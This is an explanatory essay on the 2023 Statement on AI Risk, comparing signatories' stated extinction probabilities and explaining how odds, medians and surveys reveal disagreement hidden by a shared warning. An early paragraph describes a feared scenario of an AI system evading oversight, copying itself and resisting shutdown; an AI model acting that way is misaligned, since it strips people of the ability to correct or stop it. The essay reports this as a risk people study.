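# Shared warnings about AI risk and the disagreement that numbers reveal

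## The 2023 extinction warning and what a stated probability adds

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from artificial intelligence, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. Apart from a short preamble and a list of names, the statement is a one-sentence warning: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

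The fear behind the warning is about future systems more capable than those of 2023. It takes two main forms, which Axios described for a general audience in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026). People might use very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to make biological agents, or they might lose control of an AI system that evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown.

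The signatories drew more attention than the sentence they signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest prize. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology signed too, as did philosophers, legal scholars and a former president of Estonia. No leader of Meta had signed. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

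In the preamble, the Center for AI Safety gave two reasons for keeping the statement short. People found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might make that easier. It would also create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried, meaning that the experts would all know this and know that the others knew it too. Neither purpose requires an estimate of how likely extinction is, and the statement doesn't give one. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted at the time that the statement also didn't say what the risks were, how severe the signatories thought they were, how to reduce them or who should do so.

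Scott Aaronson and Dan Hendrycks are both on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories, but they gave very different probabilities. Aaronson is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was working on safety at OpenAI in 2023. His March 2023 blog post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, gave a probability of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in the extinction of humanity. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. In 2023 he put the probability of an AI catastrophe above 80%, up from about 20% two years before, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

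Two months before the Statement appeared, a list in Astral Codex Ten (2023), a blog with many readers in the AI safety world, showed estimates from 2% to over 90% among people who took the danger seriously. Some of this spread arose because people interpreted the question differently. Aaronson remarked that the answer "crucially depends on how you phrase the question", and put existential catastrophe from all causes in the coming century far above 2%. Readers need to know what each figure measures before they can tell whether two people disagree or were answering different questions.

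### Credence, doom and extinction

A credence is the degree of confidence a person has in a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences in mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case should add up to 1, so a person who gives 2% to an event should give 98% to its not happening. A signature on the Statement has no such implication. A number also lets other people see a change of mind. Hendrycks moved from about 20% to above 80%, which no reader could have detected from signatures on two similar warnings.

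The number is still not a measurement, because there are no past extinctions by AI to count the way an insurer counts past fires. Hinton, whose own estimate Axios gave as 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Aaronson expected any attempt to justify the 2% to end in more numbers that had no support. Even so, a rough estimate is informative, because a person who says 2% and means it, even loosely, disagrees with a person who says 80%.

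People can also interpret the same figure differently. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), observed that inside an AI laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside compare it with the risk they would accept from a plane or a nuclear reactor. Both interpretations are reasonable, since someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction thinks it unlikely but is still describing a very high risk of everyone dying.

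Researchers often call such a figure a P(doom), an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term has no fixed meaning. Axios noted that some people count only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. People often give no date by which the catastrophe would have to happen.

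Existential catastrophe is the broader of the two events people most often mean. It covers human extinction and also any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment, in which people survive but never again have a say in their own future. One person's estimate can change a lot depending on which event is meant. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also signed the Statement, gave two probabilities for the ten years after the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Christiano put the chance that most humans die at 20%, and the chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" at 46%. Even the 20% includes cases in which some people survive, so quoting 46% as Christiano's estimate of the extinction risk named in the Statement would overstate it by more than a factor of two.

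### Forecasters and the middle of a group

Surveys and tournaments have collected these credences from groups of people, often including domain experts and superforecasters. A domain expert is a specialist in the risk in question, such as AI or nuclear weapons. A superforecaster is someone, whatever their profession, with one of the best records of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the post that introduced the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), described that record as one of accuracy "over short time horizons". A good record on questions that resolve within a year or two is only indirect evidence of skill on a question about the end of the century.

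Researchers usually summarize a group's answers by the median, which is the middle answer when they are sorted from lowest to highest. Suppose seven people give 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 90%. The median is 5%. The average, or mean, is about 21%, because the two highest answers pull it up. If the most worried person moved from 90% to 99%, the mean would rise but the median would still be 5%.

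A median doesn't show how far apart a group's answers are, so researchers also report the interquartile range, the span that holds the middle half of the answers. Among the seven people, it runs from 1% to 40%. Two groups can both have a median of 5%, but if the middle half of one lies between 4% and 6% and the middle half of the other lies between 0.1% and 50%, only the first group could be said to agree. The interquartile range leaves out the top and bottom quarters, and on this subject the most confident people are in those quarters.

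### Three ways to measure a gap

Take two people, one with a credence of 1% and one with 90%. The plainest measure of the gap is subtraction, which gives 89 percentage points. Division gives a ratio of 90. A third measure uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A credence of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99, and a credence of 90% to odds of 9 to 1. The second odds are 9 × 99 = 891 times the first.

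For this pair, all three measures are large, so the choice between them hardly matters, but it matters a great deal for credences of 0.001% and 1%. Those two are less than one percentage point apart, yet the second is a thousand times the first, a difference of three orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

| Two credences | Difference in percentage points | Ratio | Factor between the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
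| 0.001% and 1% | 0.999 | 1,000 | about 1,010 |
| 1% and 90% | 89 | 90 | 891 |
| 2% and 80% | 78 | 40 | 196 |
| 45% and 55% | 10 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 90% and 99.99% | 9.99 | 1.1 | 1,111 |

The difference in percentage points is the right measure for comparing how much harm people expect. Expected deaths are the number of possible deaths multiplied by their probability. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, a 0.001% chance means 80,000, and a 90% chance means 7.2 billion. On this measure, the person at 1% is much closer to the person at 0.001% than to the person at 90%. Still, calling a gap "less than one point" can mislead, because one point equals 80 million expected deaths.

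Ratios matter more when people have to set priorities. If a safety programme would remove a tenth of the risk, whatever its size, a person who puts the risk at 1% should value the programme a thousand times as highly as a person who puts it at 0.001%. Both would describe extinction as very unlikely, but the first may well rank AI near the top of the world's dangers, while the second may rank it below many more ordinary ones. At the upper end of the scale, however, comparing the chances of catastrophe by their ratio can hide a large disagreement. Credences of 90% and 99.99% are almost the same by that measure, but they imply survival chances of 10% and 0.01%, which differ a thousandfold.

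Odds avoid that defect, because the factor between two people is the same whether one asks about catastrophe or survival. They also show how much evidence separates the two. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a credence in the light of evidence (or updating), a person multiplies the old odds by a number that expresses how strongly the evidence points one way:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if catastrophe is coming / chance of seeing it if not)

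To go from 1% to 90%, a person would need evidence 891 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. Just under ten independent observations, each twice as likely in the world headed for catastrophe, would be enough. Going from 0.001% to 1% takes slightly stronger evidence, a factor of about 1,010, even though that change is invisible on an ordinary chart and the change from 1% to 90% crosses most of it. A person at 45% would need only a single modest observation to reach 55%.

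Odds and ratios need careful handling near zero. Few people have a feeling for the difference between 0.01% and 0.001%, so two respondents who give those answers may both mean "practically never", yet both measures would record a tenfold disagreement. Neither measure works for an answer of exactly 0%. Its odds are zero and stay zero whatever they are multiplied by, so no evidence could change the credence of a person who really held it.

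### An earlier case of agreement on words

American intelligence analysts once discovered a gap of this kind among themselves. In March 1951 they wrote in a formal estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had in mind 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, all of whom had agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20, a difference of 60 percentage points and a factor of 16 in the odds. The board had chosen its phrase to convey a likelihood, whereas the Statement on AI Risk contains only a claim about what the world should treat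 as a priority. A signatory who puts the risk at 2% and one who puts it at 80% could therefore both have understood the statement correctly.

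## What signing a joint warning commits a person to

People with such different credences can all sign the Statement on AI Risk because its 22 words contain one recommendation and very little else. Going through it phrase by phrase is the clearest way to see what a signatory does accept.

Mitigating a risk means reducing it or making its effects milder. A signatory therefore has to believe that people can do something useful about the danger, which excludes anyone who thinks extinction is certain whatever happens. Safety research, licensing, a treaty and a complete halt to development would all count as mitigation. So would building the technology more carefully, which is how the heads of AI companies could sign and keep building it.

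The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that such a risk exists, so anyone who signs must think its probability is above zero. The phrase contains no figure or date, so someone who expects the danger within five years and someone who expects it in two hundred can both sign. Signatories also don't have to agree on whether they fear misuse or loss of control. Only the word "extinction" is exact, and it excludes lasting disempowerment, so a person who feared only that would, strictly, have no reason to sign.

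The recommendation is that mitigation should be "a global priority", not "the" global priority, so AI need not come first. The sentence also doesn't set a budget.

"Alongside" is the loosest word in the statement. It can mean that AI belongs on the same list as pandemics and nuclear war, or that it deserves equal effort. The Center for AI Safety took the stronger line in its press release, which had a headline that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War" and quoted Hendrycks calling for "the same level of effort", but the signatories had signed only the statement itself. Equal effort could mean as much as the world does about pandemics now or as much as it ought to do. One commenter in an online forum wrote that the comparison with present efforts "isn't very reassuring", since the world neglects those dangers too. The comparison is also uneven because it sets human extinction beside pandemics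 and nuclear war in general, which could kill a great many people and still leave most of humanity alive.

### The lowest credence that fits a sincere signature

Signing the warning logically commits a person only to a probability just above zero. A person who calls the risk a global priority presumably thinks it is more likely than that, and a rough calculation suggests how much more likely.

Let *p* be a person's credence that AI will cause extinction if nobody makes an extra effort to prevent it, *a* the share of that risk which the effort would remove, and *N* the number of lives at stake. The effort then saves *p* × *a* × *N* lives in expectation. For pandemics, let *D* be the expected deaths over the same period and *b* the share of them that an equally costly effort would prevent. AI deserves a place level with pandemics when

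p × a × N ≥ b × D, which is the same as p ≥ (b × D) / (a × N)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person sees an even chance of a pandemic that kills 40 million people this century. That makes 20 million expected deaths. If effort is equally effective against both dangers, *a* and *b* cancel out, and with eight billion people alive the threshold is 20 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.25%. Aaronson's 2% is eight times as high. Other assumptions move the threshold a long way:

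| Assumptions | Lowest credence for signing |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.25% |
| The effort removes a tenth of the pandemic risk but only a hundredth of the AI risk | 2.5% |
| AI belongs on the list if the effort saves a tenth as many lives as it would for pandemics | 0.025% |
| Future generations count, which brings the lives at stake to 800 billion | 0.0025% |

The highest of these thresholds is a thousand times the lowest. Aaronson's 2% would be too low for someone who thought AI risk that much harder to reduce, and far more than enough for someone who gave weight to future generations. Two people with the same credence could therefore disagree in good faith about whether to sign. A reader who sees a name on the list learns that the person's credence is above some threshold, but not what that threshold is.

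### Why the drafters kept it short

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, suggested using a single sentence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Frequently Asked Questions*, he preferred it to a longer letter because it would draw a broader consensus. Hendrycks gave the same reason on the day of publication. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that he hoped to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks or remedies but shared a general concern. He said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The Center first showed the text to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. The text then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed it, and by publication more than 350 people had signed.

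The drafters had a recent example of the objections a more detailed text can draw. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI, published an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Altman criticised this "pause letter" for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned of extinction for many years, declined to sign because it asked for too little. Sullivan's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* notes that both men then signed the Statement. It is hard to think of a policy the Statement could have included without losing one of their signatures.

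Hendrycks told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, that with a longer statement "people might object to small details". Meyer suspected that executives supported the one-sentence statement because it advertised the power of their technology and committed them to no action that could limit their options. That may well be true of some executives, but it does not explain well why the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who had no AI product to sell, supported it. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it would deal with at least one such danger in time.

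### Bruce Schneier's signature

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the Statement and regretted it within days. His *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, dated 1 June 2023, says: "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the Statement as a comparison that put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons. He thought the world could surely put as much effort into AI as it puts into future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". When he agreed to sign, he was thinking of a talk he had given in April about human power outgrowing the systems that govern it. Then he saw newspapers report that experts were warning of extinction. He conceded that he should have paid more attention to that word and less to the comparison, and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

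The lopsided comparison makes this mistake understandable. A reader who focuses mainly on the second half of the sentence sees two familiar catastrophes and a claim that AI is comparable. But the sentence is about extinction, so by signing it Schneier recommended prioritizing something he didn't think was a danger.

Even Schneier's denial leaves some doubt about his credence. In ordinary speech, "it doesn't pose a risk" can mean that the chance is zero or that it is too small to bother about. Someone whose credence is 0.1% might well talk as Schneier did, and under some of the assumptions in the table could have signed sincerely. Krueger's credence is at the high end. Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, reported that Krueger believes extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Krueger (2026) called for a global shutdown of advanced AI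 development in *Rogue AI is already here*.

### Agreement, ambiguity and vagueness

People who differ as much as Schneier and Krueger can end up on the same list of signatories in several ways, and what a reader can infer from the list depends on how they got there.

People who sign a joint warning may agree on what to do and disagree about why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement. His *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes participants in legal disputes who settle on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without settling any question of fundamental principle. Two judges might both order a factory to pay for polluting a river, one because the farmer downstream has a right to clean water and the other because the payment will make factories more careful. Their agreement is genuine and would hold even after each read the other's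 opinion. Two years before the Statement, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed using the idea in AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They argued that researchers worried about AI's present harms and researchers worried about its long-term dangers could work together on selected projects while each group kept its own outlook.

When the wording is ambiguous, by contrast, people accept the same text because they interpret it differently. They seem to agree only until someone spells out what it means. This happened with Schneier, who withdrew his assent, though not his signature, after headlines spelled out a meaning he had not intended.

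A drafter who is deliberately vague picks a loose term because a precise one would drive some people away. "Priority" is such a term. Readers need not misunderstand it or each other, since everyone can see that it specifies no law or amount of money. But unlike the two judges, they haven't agreed on a definite result. The Center's staff were open about leaving policy out. The text is just as vague about probability, which helped in the same way, because any figure would have been too high for some signatories and too low for others.

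For signatories who do believe in some risk of extinction, Sunstein's idea only partly fits the Statement. They share a recommendation and have different reasons for it, but Sunstein's lawyers reach agreement by moving from the abstract to the particular. The Statement sets an abstract goal and leaves every particular open, including those that signatories have argued about since. A 2026 open letter by employees of leading AI companies came closer to Sunstein's model, because its drafters were more definite about the action than about the danger, while the Statement's drafters were more definite about the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the employees asked for groundwork that would make it possible to pace AI development later, and that people could support this without endorsing a particular view of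 the risks.

### What signatories of the pause letter believed

Nobody seems to have systematically interviewed the Statement's signatories about what they meant by signing, but such interviews exist for the pause letter. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Because only about a quarter replied and the students sent extra emails to people at MIT, the responses can't show how common each view was among the letter's thousands of signatories, though they do show which views were compatible with signing.

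Almost none of the respondents had much hope for a pause, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous respondent hadn't read the whole letter.

Vardi and Baeza-Yates signed because of what the letter might achieve. Baeza-Yates expected it to make an impact given the names at the top, and Vardi valued a public declaration by technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ambiguity, deliberate or not, can't explain their signatures, because "six months" and "more powerful than GPT-4" are plain enough, and both objected to what they had correctly understood. Nor can an incompletely theorized agreement on the pause, at least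 in the case of Baeza-Yates, who thought it the wrong thing to ask for. A reader can learn from a signature given for its likely effect what the person hoped to bring about, but very little about the person's credence in anything the letter contained.

Sunstein's idea describes many of the other signatories if we take their shared recommendation to be "slow down and pay attention" rather than the pause itself. Every signatory who responded thought AI development was moving too fast. Their reasons included propaganda, fraud, lost jobs, the concentration of power in a few companies and what the roboticist Alan Winfield called "bad engineering". James Koppel, a software researcher, was among the few who worried most about extinction, and argued that even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build such systems. Many people would call that probability low, but the conclusion he drew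 from it is far more drastic than the Statement's. Koppel also described the letter as an attempt to get as many people as possible to agree on "some common ground".

These findings may apply less well to the Statement, which is a single sentence and gives a signatory much less to discount than a long letter does. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, explained that one weighs up a long letter and signs if the sentiment is right "on average". Still, some people signed both. Phillip Isola of MIT, whose name is on the Center for AI Safety's list, had told Struckman and Kupiec only weeks before that he was "most worried about the weaponization of this technology" by rival countries. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), had spoken of political manipulation, companies releasing products without ordinary engineering caution, and systems that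 pursue a badly chosen objective. People with those worries can also fear extinction, but a reader could not tell from either list how much weight Isola or Barto gave to it.

### Common knowledge or a survey

The Center had a good answer to the complaint that its sentence contained so little. A short signed statement is well suited to creating common knowledge of concern, which was the aim stated in the preamble. Hendrycks told Roose it was a common misconception, even among AI researchers, that only "a handful of doomers" worried about extinction, and that many people would in fact express such concerns in private. If each of ten colleagues is worried but believes the other nine would laugh, all ten stay silent. A public list can end this by making it easier to speak up, because each of them sees the other names and knows that the others see them too.

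For this use, names matter more than numbers, because an anonymous survey might show that half of a field is worried without showing a young researcher which professors are safe to approach. One commenter in the forum discussion made nearly this point when complaining that the Center was slow to publish new signatures. The commenter said many academics would find it more useful to know who had signed at their own university than to know that Hinton had. It also helps that the Statement leaves out policy. A refusal to sign it has fewer explanations than a refusal to sign the pause letter, which might have come from someone who was unworried or from someone who was worried but opposed a pause.

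In the same discussion another commenter, replying to news of Schneier's post, argued that a survey in which the notable signatories listed the risks and gave their probability for each would have had more impact than a petition. A third wanted all the signatories to rate the dangers in the Center's own overview of catastrophic AI risks, using a spreadsheet with a column for whether each was actual or theoretical. Such a survey would have exposed Schneier's misunderstanding before publication. It would also have tested a guess that he quoted with approval from Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, three critics of the Statement. They thought most signatories believed that runaway AI was still some way off and would need a significant scientific advance. Nobody could check this against the list of signatories.

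The commenters were right that the list didn't reveal how likely the signatories thought the risk was. It showed only that several hundred prominent people were willing to be seen supporting the sentence. Fewer people would probably have taken part if they had been asked for figures, because a named probability is easier to mock than a signature and readers would ask where the number came from. Newspapers might also have reported a wide spread of answers as proof that the experts had no idea, which would have defeated the Center's purpose. These are reasons for not printing figures in the Statement itself, but they don't show that readers learned enough without them. The Center could have followed its list with an anonymous survey of the same people.

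### The argument for asking for numbers

The commenters' proposal depends on a longer argument, which has five premises:

1. People who sign the same warning have different credences.
2. The text of the warning hides the differences from its readers.
3. Asking the signatories for figures reveals the differences.
4. The differences revealed are real, and do not arise because people answered different questions or picked their numbers carelessly.
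5. Knowing about the differences changes what someone believes or does.

If all five premises are true, readers are better off with a warning and its signatories' figures than with the warning alone. The Statement's wording is enough to show that it hides any differences between signatories, since a person could sign it with a credence anywhere from a fraction of 1% to near certainty. The other premises need evidence about people. If every signatory had put the risk at 10%, the text would have been just as uninformative, but readers would have lost little by not seeing the figures.

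Revealing a disagreement does not always require numbers. Asking "Do you think AI could cause human extinction?" would have revealed Schneier's disagreement, but not the one between Aaronson and Hendrycks, who would both have answered yes. Asking those two for numbers can reveal their disagreement, provided both have the same event and date in mind.

A signatory who puts the risk from AI at 2% and hears that a respected colleague puts it at 80% may reconsider, or may decide that the colleague is wrong. If both already support the same safety measures, the gap might make no practical difference to either of them. It could still matter to a minister who has read the list of names and has to decide how much money or delay the warning justifies.

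## How far apart people who agree with the warning are in their numbers

The argument for asking for numbers starts from the claim that people who sign the same warning assign different probabilities to what it warns about. Readers can check this for signatories who have given public estimates. The ten people below are all on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories and are listed roughly in order of their estimates. "Doom" marks an estimate that circulates without a definition of the event, and a dash marks one that circulates without a deadline.

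| Signatory | Estimate | Date | Event | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | above zero | October 2025 | doom | – |
| Demis Hassabis | above zero | February 2024 | doom | – |
| Scott Aaronson | 5–50% | October 2026 | humans doom themselves, with AI as one of the causes | – |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | September 2026 | human extinction | within ten years |
| Vitalik Buterin | 12% | August 2025 | doom | – |
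| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | October 2026 | human extinction | in the coming decades |
| Yoshua Bengio | about 20% | July 2023 | a catastrophic outcome | – |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | – |
| Dan Hendrycks | over 80% | 2023 | doom | – |
| Max Tegmark | over 90% | April 2025 | doom | – |

Buterin founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Tegmark is a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Buterin's estimate is 12%, and Hendrycks's is at least 80%. To move from 12% to 80%, a person would need evidence about 29 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Some of that gap may exist because they define doom differently. Only Hubinger gave both an exact event and an exact deadline.

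Bengio explained how he reached his figure. He saw a 50% chance that AI would match human abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI systems or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, which is higher than his figure, so he must have allowed for something else, perhaps the chance that such an attack would fail. Because he gave his steps and not just a percentage, someone who disagrees can say which step is wrong.

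Altman has said that the risk is big enough to take seriously, and Hassabis has said that it is worth researching very carefully, but they had already implied this by signing the warning. "Not zero" could mean 0.1% or 60%, so these statements don't show how large either man thinks the risk is. As heads of AI companies, they have more to lose than a professor does by giving a definite figure, although Amodei, who runs a competing company, gave Axios his.

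Other signatories have given ranges so wide that they barely answer the question. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted an interviewer's suggestion of more than 10% and less than 90%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" about the risk of extinction soon after human-level AI arrives, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. According to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, he said this in 2011, twelve years before he signed the Statement.

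### Hinton's several numbers

The table lists Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, but in 2024 he said his personal view was that the risk was more than 50%. He reaches the lower figure by also taking into account the opinions of people who are less worried. It is sensible to give some weight to well-informed colleagues, but if other signatories do the same before they answer, the table understates how far apart their own reasoning would put them.

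Hinton has also given different accounts of what the number is for. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained that it had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied in a Guardian interview, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). He said he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

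A month before that interview, Hinton had defended the size of the number on the BBC programme Newsnight. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he told the presenter that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate, that nobody really knew how to make one, and that it would be silly to say 1%. Someone who only wanted to raise the alarm would have no reason to reject 1%, which is alarming enough. Hinton evidently has a rough probability in mind and thinks it is accurate to within about a factor of ten.

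### Who stands at each end

Signatories' estimates do go above 90%, as a common summary says. The same summary puts the low end at about 1%, but it is hard to find a signatory who has given 1% as a best guess.

Aaronson's 2% is the lowest single figure with a clear origin, but it did not begin as a forecast. Early in 2023 he wrote that he might accept a probability of existential catastrophe as high as 0.02, which he called his "Faust parameter", in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers mistook this for a forecast, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why his estimate was so low. Aaronson worked out an actual estimate only after that. He confined the 2% to extinction with the generative AI race as a central cause, and he thought the race at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity.

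In October 2026, Aaronson answered 5–50%, depending on the definition of doom. His answer covered every kind of self-inflicted doom in which AI plays a causal part, a much broader event than the one he had put at 2%. He has also become more worried. In a post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that the least he could do was update. The two figures alone don't show how much of the increase comes from his change of mind rather than from the broader question.

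The other low figure belongs to William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford. The March 2023 list in Astral Codex Ten had him at 3%. He has since given a range of 1–10%, and also a range of 1–40% for the risk of an AI takeover. The "about 1%" in the common summary is therefore the bottom of MacAskill's ranges and nobody's central estimate. Schneier might well have given a lower number if anyone had asked him, but he regretted signing, so he would be an odd example of what people who accept the warning believe.

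The highest figures come from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Axios gave his estimate as 99.99%, and other accounts range from 99.9% to 99.999999%. The odds at the top of that range are about 100,000 times the odds at the bottom, which is roughly the factor that separates 1% from 99.9%. No evidence about an unprecedented event could be precise enough to support such distinctions, so it seems best to read all of Yampolskiy's figures as "practically certain".

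Yudkowsky is probably the signatory people most associate with certainty, yet his number is poorly documented. Astral Codex Ten wrote only that he "seems to think" it is above 90%, and lists now often print "over 95%" with no date. Hinton once credited him with 99.999%. The website of the book he wrote with Soares rejects this, calling it "an insane degree of confidence", and also objects to giving a single probability at all. One person may give a high figure because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it could but won't. If readers assume everyone means the first, the figures may discourage them from trying to prevent one.

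The upper end doesn't depend on either man, however. Tegmark is at over 90%, and so was Connor Leahy in November 2024. Leahy ran the AI safety company Conjecture when he signed. A fair summary is that the individual figures range from 2% or 3% to over 90%, with several people at the top and only Aaronson and MacAskill, in 2023, at the bottom.

Some signatories think that other signatories' estimates are mistaken. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the chance of doom at 70% in 2023 and said that people who thought it less than about 20% likely were "being very unreasonable". That criticism applies to Aaronson and MacAskill, and to at least part of Hinton's range. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had little sympathy for anyone confident that, if very powerful AI arrives soon, the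 chance of an AI takeover is under 10% or over 90%.

### The signatories who volunteer a figure

Besides Altman and Hassabis, at least 25 signatories have a figure or a range on record. Nine are at 70% or above, including David Krueger at 75% and the computer scientists Andrew Critch and David Duvenaud at 85%. Eight are between 10% and 25%, including the philosopher Toby Ord and the podcaster Lex Fridman at 10%. Three are near 50%, only MacAskill is at the low end, and four gave ranges too wide to place in any of these groups. The estimates are not all for the same event, so the count is rough, but the figures don't cluster around a middle value. Many people seem to think catastrophe is unlikely but far from negligible, many think it is the most likely outcome, and few are in between.

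The 25 signatories were not chosen at random, so their figures don't show that a third of all signatories put the risk above 70%. They are also only about 7% of even the early list, which had more than 350 names on the day of publication. Buterin, Critch and Duvenaud all gave their figures on *Doom Debates*, an interview show about AI catastrophe whose guests have usually thought a great deal about the subject and expect the question. The list also includes climate scientists, lawyers, physicians and a former astronaut, whom interviewers rarely ask for a P(doom).

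This selection could push the figures in either direction. Very worried people have a reason to publicise their numbers, and interviewers have a reason to invite people who will give striking ones. That would make the people on the list seem more alarmed than they are. But employees of AI companies may keep high figures to themselves. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press and express fear in private.

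Figures from two signatories are enough to prove that people with very different credences signed the same sentence. To find out how common each position is, someone has to survey a whole group, including the people who would never have volunteered an answer.

### An audience at Harvard

The cleanest test would ask the same people about the Statement's sentence and for a probability. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports such a test with an audience at Harvard University, where Greg Kestin teaches physics. Nate Soares, who signed the Statement, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the argument of his and Yudkowsky's book. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience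 asked questions for another 13.

The audience answered an anonymous poll on their phones before and after the talk. They rated their agreement with the Statement's sentence, quoted word for word, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They also chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", for the probability that future progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a way just as lasting and severe. For this question, they were to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

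Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people (83) agreed with the Statement, 73% of them strongly, while 43% (38) put the risk below 40%. Only six people did not agree, so at least 32 of the 38 who gave a figure below 40% agreed with the Statement. By the same reasoning, at least 45 people agreed and put the risk at 40% or higher. Sincere agreement was therefore common both among people who put the risk below 40% and among those who put it at 40% or higher.

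The label for every range below 40% included the word "unlikely", such as "possible but unlikely" for 20–40%. So at least 32 people called the catastrophe unlikely and also called its prevention a global priority. These views are consistent, because people often take precautions against unlikely disasters. But if a journalist had reported only the 93%, readers would not have learned that any of these people thought the catastrophe unlikely.

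The poll was too coarse to show how widely people who think the risk is small might differ. Someone at 4% and someone at 0.001% would both have chosen "under 5%", although their credences differ by a factor of 4,000. That range, the lowest, was labelled "very unlikely or impossible", so it also grouped people who see a small risk with people who see none.

### Before and after the talk

The talk moved the probabilities more than it moved agreement with the sentence, which had little room to rise.

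| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the Statement's sentence | 93% | 96% |
| Agreed strongly | 73% | 85% |
| Median range for the risk | 40–60% | 60–80% |
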